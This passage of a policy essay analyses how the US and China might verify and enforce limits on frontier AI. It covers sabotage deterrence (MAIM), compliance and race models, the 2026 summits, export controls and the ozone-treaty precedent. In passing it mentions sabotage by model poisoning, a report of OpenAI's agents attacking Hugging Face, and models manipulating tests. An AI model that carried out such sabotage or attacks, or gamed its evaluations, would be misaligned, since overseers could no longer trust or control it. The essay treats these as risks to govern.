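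The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 22 June, the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. American estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency's inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. If enriched further, that would be enough for around ten bombs.

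An AI agreement could copy the Iran deal's reversed veto, which worked as designed when the Europeans finally used it. Governments would probably use such a clause sooner if a limited breach brought back only some of the sanctions. The agreement would also need a penalty for a country that abandoned it while the others were complying. The Iran deal had none, and it is hard to see how anyone could have enforced one against the United States.

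### Threatening sabotage instead of signing a treaty

Some strategists think that the threat of attacks like those on Iran could restrain AI development without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each country would expect this and so would not try. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The three deny that they are advocating attacks, and present MAIM as largely a description of how powerful states would behave anyway.

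The sabotage could escalate in stages. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a country might start with cyberattacks or model poisoning (secretly corrupting a model during its development). In extreme cases, it might destroy data centres or chip factories. The threat alone might make governments restrain their own companies. But this would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and could stop it.

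MAIM has a big practical advantage over a treaty because it needs no ratification or foreign inspectors. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM would slow both sides down, whereas a country in a race tries to slow its rival and speed itself up. The main question is whether either side could know when to act.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on this weakness. In nuclear deterrence, a government retaliates after an attack that it can hardly fail to notice, whereas under MAIM it would have to act beforehand, based on what it thought a rival's software might soon be able to do. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that MAIM assumes outsiders can recognise and interrupt progress at some stage before it leads to AI smarter than humans. There may be no such stage if the decisive step is a better training method that a few researchers discover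 on a small number of chips.

False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is running a dangerous secret project. If it is, intelligence agencies have a 90% chance of raising the alarm, and if it isn't, they have a 5% chance of raising one anyway. Then

chance that an alarm is correct = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

Nearly three quarters of the alarms would be false. If an equally reliable, independent inspection also pointed to a violation, the chance that the violation was real would rise to about 87%. Under MAIM, a government might have to order an attack without that second piece of evidence.

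An attack could also escalate into a war. If China bombed a data centre in Virginia, the American president would be under enormous pressure to strike back, and could not be sure that the data centre was the only target. American leaders would be just as unsure how China would react to an attack on its territory. Both sides know this, so each may doubt that the other would bomb anything over a small step towards superintelligence, and could then take many such steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford considers the comparison with nuclear deterrence and is sceptical that sabotage would work.

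Another objection, from *Against racing to AGI*, is that covert sabotage could become impossible as AI improves surveillance and computer security. Countries would then have only missile attacks left to threaten each other with, which would be dangerously unstable. For safety, developers need better security to stop criminals and foreign governments from stealing their models, but every improvement would also make it harder for a rival to stop a dangerous project without bombing it.

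*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. States would be tempted to use sabotage even if no one had written a theory about it. The paper argues that the right stabilising measures could turn that temptation into a workable form of deterrence.

This is a good answer to critics who treat MAIM as a reckless invention, because ignoring the danger of sabotage would not remove it. It is less convincing on detection. Rivals could detect more if they exchanged information, agreed on clear limits and let each other check suspicious sites, but those steps would amount to most of an arms control agreement. MIRI's proposal resembles MAIM in that both ultimately rely on force. In 2023, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium whose signatories would "be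 willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A treaty would, however, give governments a chance to ask questions and inspect a site before attacking it.

### Penalties for the United States or China

Every response is weaker against the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance matters most. Either can veto action in the Security Council, and under MIRI's draft either could block an inspection. Both also have nuclear weapons, so a military attack on either would risk catastrophe even if it succeeded.

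Arms control provides a discouraging precedent. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. Washington consulted, complained and imposed some sanctions, then left the treaty in August 2019. Russia kept the missile despite five years of pressure from the world's largest economy.

The United States and China can nevertheless hurt each other's economies quickly. In April 2025, Washington raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. Beijing raised its own to 125% and began requiring licences to export several rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. Some car factories soon ran short of parts. In May, the two governments cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points. The episode suggests that either country could do serious economic harm within weeks, soon enough to discourage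 a violation with only a modest benefit, such as exceeding a training limit by a factor of two.

Economic pressure would probably not stop a government that thought it was months away from a decisive advantage. It might accept a deep recession if it expected to be strong enough soon to ignore the sanctions. The other country would need a direct way to stop it from using its chips. Scher and colleagues mention several options that they left out of their main draft. Both countries could install switches in the monitored data centres that let either one permanently shut down the other's chips. Or they could keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if one side left the agreement.

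Another option is to build chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew their permission. The renewals would have to be frequent. In the earlier breakout example, a million chips finished the training run in about two weeks, so permission that lasts a month could expire too late. With weekly renewals, the chips would stop about halfway through that run, but if better methods cut the required compute to a quarter, even a week would be too long.

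These locks would give each government a powerful weapon against the other. During a dispute over Taiwan, for example, Washington could refuse a renewal and shut down Chinese hospitals and banks that had come to depend on AI, and Beijing could do the same to American ones. The risk would be smaller if the locks applied only to chips that can train new models, since chips hardwired with an approved model could keep those services running.

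If there are no such locks, the remaining penalty is that the other country resumes development too. This needs no vote, and a violator that wants to stay ahead has reason to fear it. The threat is believable under pacing, where both governments think they can develop AI fairly safely if they go slowly, but much less so under a halt. A government that signed because it thinks superintelligence would kill everyone can hardly threaten to build it in response, so that government would depend far more on inspections, locks and, in the end, sabotage.

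## Bringing the United States and China to an agreement

Other countries could do little to punish the United States or China for breaking an agreement, so it would last only if both governments preferred to keep it. Each government's preference would depend partly on what it could gain by cheating and how likely it would be to get caught.

### When it pays to comply

Suppose that, compared with keeping the agreement, a government gains g if it cheats undetected and loses L if others catch it. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p) × g − p × L on average. The government does better by complying when this is negative, which means

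p > g / (g + L)

With g = 4 and L = 6, p must exceed 0.4, so inspectors could miss more than half of all violations and a government that cheated would still lose more than it gained on average. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes much the same argument without the formula. Wagman, who used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, argues that perfect verification is impossible and that negotiators should aim to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that both governments prefer to comply.

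The required chance of detection, p, depends heavily on how much cheating could gain or lose a country. If other countries could only impose a loss of 1, p would have to exceed 0.8. If cheating could bring a decisive advantage worth 40, p would have to exceed 0.87 even with a loss of 6. Modest rules are therefore easier to enforce than drastic ones. A company that ignored Amodei's 60-day waiting period would gain a few weeks, while a government that secretly built superintelligence during a halt might expect to dominate the world.

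Detection also has to come early enough. A government that already has a decisive advantage has little to fear from penalties, so p should be the probability that others discover a violation in time to stop it. If inspectors would find 80% of secret projects but only half of those in time, p is 0.4.

A government decides whether to cheat based on its own estimate of the chance of detection. If it believes it has outwitted the inspectors, it may cheat even when the true chance is 90%. Inspectors therefore have a reason to demonstrate their methods to both sides, even though this would also give a violator some idea of how to evade them.

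### Whether winning is better than joint restraint

The inequality assumes that a government would be better off if it cheated successfully. When this is true of both sides, and both would still rather restrain themselves together than race, they face a prisoner's dilemma. But if both would prefer joint restraint even to winning, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. These illustrative numbers show how much one government values each outcome:

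| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the other does not | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| The other races and it does not | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the chance that the other government restrains itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3q and racing is worth 4q + (1 − q), so racing is always better by 1. In the assurance game, restraint is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so restraint is better whenever q exceeds 0.5. Two governments in an assurance game need enough evidence that the other side is probably keeping its word, which inspectors could provide, but they do not have to threaten each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also need penalties.

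Which of these games the United States and China are playing depends on how dangerous their leaders think superintelligence is. Suppose a leader values winning safely at 10, joint restraint at 3 and a catastrophe at −50. If d is the chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe, then

value of winning = 10 × (1 − d) − 50 × d = 10 − 60d

This falls below 3 when d exceeds about 12%. A leader who puts the risk at 2% would rather win the race, while one who puts it at 20% would rather nobody raced. The threshold depends on the made-up values, but evidence about the danger could clearly help an agreement as much as a heavier penalty would.

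American leaders talk as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general. VOA quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good". Changing his view would take persuasive evidence from a source he trusts. A warning from China would probably not be enough, because American officials could suspect Beijing was exaggerating the danger to slow them down.

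### What models of a race add

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how much safety developers would give up to win a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

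A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

It is fairly easy to work out the result for two teams that know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The other team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and would then get a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s on average. The leader can therefore be as careful as it likes until the first number exceeds the second, which gives

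s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader is ahead by 0.4 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls to 20%. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

Additional teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are then usually closer in capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the danger, because teams cut more corners when they can see that the race is close. If two such teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50% instead of 67%.

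This is a useful warning for governments that plan to exchange information about AI. If the United States and China tell each other how capable their newest models are, each may discover that the other is closer than it thought. It is safer to share evidence that a limit is working, such as the number of idle chips in a data centre. But teams in the model cannot sign an agreement, inspect each other or change course halfway, so the model describes the situation that an agreement is supposed to change.

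A later model casts doubt on whether racing always leads to carelessness. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues modeled developers who compete over many rounds and imitate whoever does best. The outcome depends on how soon someone can win. In a short race, developers who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, although private and public interests conflict only under some conditions. In a long race, society is sometimes better off when developers take more risks, so strict safety rules could do harm.

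In the model, the case for rules is stronger when the race is short, as leaders who expect superintelligence within a few years believe it is. Leaders who think superintelligence is decades away can use the same model to argue against an early halt.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI during Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The following week, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The two sides signed nothing in May, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

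They got somewhat further in September, when Xi visited Washington. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted curbs. The governments still agreed to hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, set up a channel for reporting incidents, and speed up work on communications for military crises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

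ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical texts that the two governments published about the dialogue. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference could matter in a treaty, because a promise to control "super intelligence" would cover every chatbot as Trump uses the term, but no existing system as most researchers use it.

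In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it is also unclear which incidents are serious enough for the incident channel and what each side would have to tell the other. A government can report only what it knows, and OpenAI needed about a week to find evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so Washington could not have warned Beijing during the attack. For the channel to work quickly, both governments would have to require their companies to report incidents to them within hours.

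Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worked on the channel before the September summit, explained its purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should protect against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of them, but said they should have no illusions about their differences.

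Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Trump rejected "globalist" regulation in a speech there, but later told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the two presidents discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump's remarks are easier to reconcile if he objects mainly to international bodies and expensive rules. He might then accept a cheap limit that Washington and Beijing had negotiated directly.

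The most specific result concerned the military. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In its account of the meeting, China's foreign ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

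Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. They haven't said whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. Inspectors could hardly check this anyway, because a weapon that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't. Since a violation is so unlikely to be detected, each side will keep the promise only if it sees no advantage in breaking it. That is plausible for decisions that could start a war by mistake, but less so in a battle where the faster side wins. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless the limits are clear, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

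The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The presidents must also deal with tariff cuts and a trade truce there, so AI may not get much of their time. Officials had not settled the details of the incident channel as of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

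### What each government wants

The US government wants to cooperate on safety where it can do so without losing its lead. Bessent described competition and military safeguards as very different. "We must stay ahead," he said of competition. He called Chinese models dangerous and said that the best defence against AI-assisted attacks was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. That policy would be hard to reconcile with any agreement that slowed those laboratories down.

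The Chinese government talks more about safety and coordination, but its published statements on the September and November meetings do not commit it to any limit on training, chips or research. Xi gives up little by calling for human control. A better test of China's commitment would be whether it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Neither side has publicly offered the other such access.

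The two countries also have different interests in how an agreement limits AI development. If both have to stop at a fixed capability, the country that is behind can catch up and the leader loses its advantage. Scher and colleagues admit that their halt would have this effect. If both have to slow down by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead, and the other country has to agree by treaty to stay behind. Washington is likely to prefer a proportional slowdown, and Beijing a fixed limit. The AI Futures Project's ceiling, which both countries would raise together, is a compromise because it removes the American lead at first but lets both keep advancing.

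Some Chinese scholars are optimistic about cooperation. A commentary on the May summit by Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Wu Xinbo, who heads the university's Institute of International Studies, told the Global Times that working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. He did not think the Republican losses in the midterm elections had changed Trump's basic approach to China. But state newspapers have little reason to print scholars who disagree with official policy, so such quotes are weak evidence of what Chinese experts think in private.

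A pause in frontier development meets much more scepticism. In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Yao Xu and four colleagues examine Anthropic's 4 June proposal for a joint, verifiable slowdown by laboratories in several countries. They doubt that anyone could verify it, because developers can train models secretly in private data centres and outsiders can hardly detect a new algorithm. They also argue that the technology might go through several generations while governments negotiated, and that a pause could never cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups that work on AI.

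The last objection is weaker than it looks, since few of those groups have enough chips to train a frontier model. Negotiators could address the second objection by letting a small council change the limits quickly. The first is the most serious. Inspectors can probably find a large training run, but they would often miss research on algorithms, as Yao and colleagues argue.

They also question Anthropic's motives. The company confidentially filed to go public three days before it called for the slowdown. They cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, to help it use the Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. Even if the company is sincere, a Chinese official who reads this has good reason to wonder whether the slowdown would apply to American intelligence agencies. A credible American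 proposal would therefore have to cover government projects as well as companies.

### Whether export controls help or hurt

Supporters of export controls think a larger lead would let the United States be cautious without falling behind. IFP estimates that existing controls give the United States about ten times as much AI computing power as China and a lead of about eight months. Stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the computing advantage to well over 100 times and add several months to the lead. One American industry estimate is that stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models could add another seven months. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case. American companies could then move some of their chips from automated research to alignment and security, and Washington would have more leverage in negotiations.

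IFP estimates that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. Their advantage in actual use is much smaller because Chinese companies also buy approved American chips, smuggle restricted ones, use intermediaries to have chips made abroad, and rent computing power in other countries. The White House says Moonshot AI used Nvidia chips in Thailand to train Kimi K3, which IFP describes as the best Chinese model. The November rule on remote access is meant to stop such rentals. IFP also wants Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would lead to a ban on selling China an entire class of lithography machines.

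Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports the argument, since a leader who is further ahead (a larger Δ) can be more careful. But the model treats enmity as fixed, and export controls may increase it. Suppose stricter controls raise the American lead from 0.4 to 0.5 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.8 to about 0.63, and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to about 38%. Nobody can measure enmity on such a scale, so this example does not prove that controls are harmful, but it shows that a bigger lead is not enough to reduce the risk if the other side becomes much more determined to win.

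He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, told the Global Times that the two countries must manage their dispute over the November rule to keep relations from getting worse, and that the United States should take concrete steps to address it. Xi met Trump days after the Commerce Department issued the rule and still called for coordination on AI safety, so the controls have evidently not made talks impossible. But they may make China unwilling to accept inspections that would reveal how its companies get their chips.

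Export controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent noted how few H200s Chinese companies were ordering "as they try to build out their own chip stack", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is wrong, Washington will lose much of its leverage, and inspectors will have to track a second supply chain that American companies know little about. Stricter controls on chipmaking equipment could delay this, but they would also give Beijing more reason to spend as much as it needs to on its own chip industry.

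Restrictions on chip exports are useful in negotiations with China only if Washington is willing to ease some of them. IFP recommends that Congress write some of the restrictions into law. This would stop a president from trading them for soybean purchases, but could also rule out trading them for inspections. Congress could instead let the president ease specific restrictions once China had accepted specific checks. For example, American companies could sell more chips to a Chinese data centre that had permanent inspectors and slow outside connections, where the chips would be much harder to use for secret training.

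A larger lead also helps safety only if Washington uses it to proceed more cautiously, and Qian doubts that any lead will feel large enough for that. IFP itself expects any lead to be temporary, because developers may be getting at least ten times as much out of the same training compute each year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of a rival's computing power could match the results of the rival's training run about a year later.

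Controls can therefore help the United States slow down for several months without losing its lead. A longer slowdown requires China's cooperation, and controls help secure that only if China believes it could get them eased, which it currently has little reason to believe.

### Public opinion

American voters could push their government towards an agreement, but existing polls provide little evidence of whether they would. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence did not establish what Americans would accept in a treaty with China. IFP cites a Gallup poll in which a large majority opposed having an AI data centre in their area. Fourteen states are considering statewide moratoriums on data centres, and New York has paused permits for the largest new ones. However, this opposition may not translate into support for a treaty, because people who object to a nearby data centre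 may be worried about electricity bills and may also object to Chinese inspectors there.

A poll would be more useful if it described a specific agreement and its drawbacks, including foreign inspections of American data centres and possible delays to new medical treatments. Pollsters could also ask half the respondents about a slowdown by the United States alone and the other half about one that China joined, to measure how much China's participation affects support. In China, respondents may hesitate to criticise official policy, so even a carefully designed poll would be harder to interpret.

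Public pressure could also lead to bad policy. IFP fears that after a serious incident, politicians might rush into something like a ban on all new data centres, which would stop useful work without specifically addressing dangerous research. If negotiators had already drafted an agreement, politicians would have a better alternative.

### A path in stages

Neither government is ready to accept strict limits, so both MIRI and IFP suggest starting with smaller steps. Scher and colleagues present six stages as one hypothetical path, not a recommendation. The fourth is their full agreement. In the fifth, countries use the time this gains to solve alignment and prepare society, and in the sixth they build superintelligence safely. IFP does not propose a halt, but it recommends similar preparations in case automated AI research becomes dangerous. The table combines the early steps from both organizations.

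| Step | What Washington and Beijing would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build confidence | Declare shared principles, promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and open secure channels | Dialogue and incident channel agreed, with few details |
| Agree on tests | Exchange test methods and write joint guidelines for automated AI research | Bessent expects an exchange of test methods |
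| Try out verification | Disclose major AI systems and data centres in confidence, announce large training runs, and test inspection methods | No joint trials announced |
| Set limits | Restrict training, chips and research, with inspections | No limits agreed; Trump rejects "globalist" regulation but says he is open to moderate safety rules |

The first step requires little of either government, but a pledge about cyberattacks would be hard to verify because attackers can disguise where an attack came from. The pledge would mainly give both governments a clear rule to cite when they complain. The incident channel is more useful, particularly if officials practise with it before an emergency.

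Joint guidelines would require more technical work. IFP wants the two countries to use their new dialogue to agree on how companies should manage the risks of automated AI research. It sees a precedent in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from both countries signed in Seoul in 2024. Those commitments were voluntary, like the White House Accord. But if both countries used the same tests, their governments could at least agree on which results are dangerous.

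Wagman would also have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual surge in chip use. If these appeared faster than safeguards improved, both countries would slow or pause specified work before a model became dangerous. Wagman considers this more realistic than negotiating a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. But many of the warning signs are visible only inside companies, so each government would need some way to confirm what the other's companies reported.

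The United States and China could start verification trials before agreeing to a limit. Each country might offer one ordinary data centre that does no secret work, and let the other's engineers install meters and rerun declared jobs. IFP suggests that the governments first discuss which technologies to use and whether they or a third party would do the checking. A failed trial would do far less harm than a failed treaty, and a successful one would raise both sides' estimates of p.

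Scher and colleagues also want the two countries to make confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, including their capabilities, hardware and data centre locations. Model weights and algorithms would remain secret. The governments would announce major training runs in advance, much as nuclear powers announce missile tests. Starting with the data centres would be wise, given Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information. An announcement that a rival is about to train a much stronger model might cause the rush it was meant to prevent, unless a limit on training was already close.

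Step-by-step arms control took more than two decades during the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles in 1972, and did not agree to extensive inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987. That pace would be too slow if dangerous AI arrives within a few years. The United States and China could save time by working on several steps at once. Engineers could test inspection methods while diplomats write joint guidelines and lawyers draft limits that would take effect only if both governments later approved them.

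Another weakness of working in stages is that either side can stop at any point. Leaders may present a dialogue as proof that they have dealt with the problem and never go on to negotiate limits. Unrelated disputes can also interrupt the work. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The governments could agree from the start to keep the incident channel open during other disputes, since they are most likely to misread an AI incident during a crisis.

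## Bringing in the other states

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, some of their companies might try to get around the limits by working elsewhere. Researchers can move abroad, and a company can rent chips wherever the local government allows it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) estimates that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing power equivalent to 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States and 231,000 for China. At the usual 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 79,000 chips working together could finish the run from the breakout example in about six months.

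Those chips belong to many owners in six countries, who would struggle to combine them. But the figures come from Epoch AI's data, which is incomplete. The European Union also plans to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. Even if those chips were only as fast as H100s, one gigafactory could finish the run in less than five months.

### Which states matter most

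An agreement would first need the countries that supply the chip industry. These include Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan, whose companies make much of the equipment and many of the chemicals, and Germany, where Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's most advanced machines. If all five joined, a country that stayed out could hardly get new advanced chips except by smuggling. If Taiwan or South Korea stayed out and sold to anyone, other holdouts could build up a dangerous stock of chips within a few years.

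Taiwan is the most awkward case, because China claims it as part of its territory and would not sign a treaty with it as a state. But Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and IAEA inspectors check its nuclear sites under an arrangement that involves the United States. Negotiators could make a similar arrangement for TSMC's factories, though Taiwan would probably refuse inspectors from mainland China.

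Countries that host large data centres, such as Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, may be easier to win over. Most of the chips there serve foreign companies, so a host government would mainly lose investment and rental income, and it could keep much of both if the data centres switched to permitted work. Britain, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India would have more to give up, because they have the researchers and money to try building their own frontier models.

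Russia has few advanced chips, but it has nuclear weapons, a veto in the UN Security Council and years of experience living under sanctions. Other countries have relatively little to offer it or threaten it with, so they would have to rely on keeping chips out of Russia and watching for a secret AI project.

Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state, especially as governments learn more about the risks. This is plausible for the many countries that have no frontier AI project to give up. A treaty on a very different problem provides the best evidence of how to persuade the rest.

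### How the ozone treaty grew

In the 1980s, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These chemicals damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production and use of CFCs. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 states accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country had to act much earlier than its main competitors. It took effect in January 1989. Every country in the UN has since joined, and they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls.

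The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed outside it by restricting trade with them. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country could avoid these restrictions without joining if it kept to the treaty's limits and reported its data.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person got ten extra years to comply. This was not enough for China and India, which wanted richer countries to pay for the switch to other chemicals. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching. It had $160 million for its first three years, and the members promised up to $80 million more if other countries joined, mainly with China and India in mind. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Richer countries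 have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund.

A simple model shows how trade limits and funding work together. Let T be the value of a country's trade in the restricted goods, m the share of that trade it does with members, F the aid it would receive and G what it would gain by ignoring the limits. It does better by joining if

m × T + F > G

With T = 10, G = 4 and no aid, a country should join once members account for more than 40% of its trade. Aid worth 2 lowers that threshold to 20%. Each country that joins increases the members' share of trade for those still outside, so a treaty that begins with the largest markets can keep growing without much further pressure.

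For AI chips, m would be close to 100% from the start if the main suppliers joined. Hardly any holdout could make its own advanced chips, whereas China and India could make their own CFCs. In this respect, trade limits should work better for AI than they did for the ozone layer.

### Where the likeness fails

Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so the treaty would still have solved 99% of the problem if countries with 1% of world consumption had refused to join. With AI, a single holdout that built a misaligned superintelligence could make everyone else's compliance worthless. Giving developing countries ten extra years to comply, as the ozone treaty did, would be similarly dangerous for limits on training, but it would do little harm for setting up a chip registry.

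The gain from staying outside (G) is also much larger than it was for CFCs, where a country that kept using them saved some money. A government that kept developing AI while everyone else had stopped might expect to overtake the United States, and this temptation grows as more of its rivals join. No realistic amount of aid would outweigh it for a leader who believed that superintelligence was close and safe. Aid can help persuade governments that mostly want AI for hospitals, schools and business.

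Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs. AI companies could keep selling existing models during a halt, but they would have no substitute for the more capable models they had hoped to build.

Finally, scientists could check compliance with the ozone treaty by sampling the air, but they cannot detect AI training runs this way. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and measurements in South Korea and Japan later helped trace much of the increase to eastern China.

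Payments can backfire, as they did under a related UN climate programme. Factories earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant. Some factories increased production to earn more credits. If an AI agreement paid countries to give up chips, some might buy chips just to be paid for giving them up. Members could avoid this by basing payments on the chips each country owned on an earlier date.

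### Access, security and shared expertise

Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant states access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The value of that offer became clear in June 2026, when the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. According to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), French President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" but welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous. He also announced more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

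At their summit in Evian that month, the G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that the partners could be countries or companies, and would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. A government offered access in return for signing a treaty would have the same worry.

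To address a similar fear about nuclear fuel, the IAEA keeps a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that countries can buy from if political disputes cut off their normal supply. Under an AI agreement, several countries could keep copies of approved models and enough chips to run them, and promise to serve any compliant country whose supplier had cut it off. The extra copies would make the models easier to steal, but this would matter little for models whose weights were already public.

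Members could also offer security guarantees. American protection helped persuade Japan and West Germany to do without nuclear weapons. Ukraine received security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States in 1994 when it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. A small state may therefore prefer help it can use immediately, such as early warnings, software fixes and defensive AI models.

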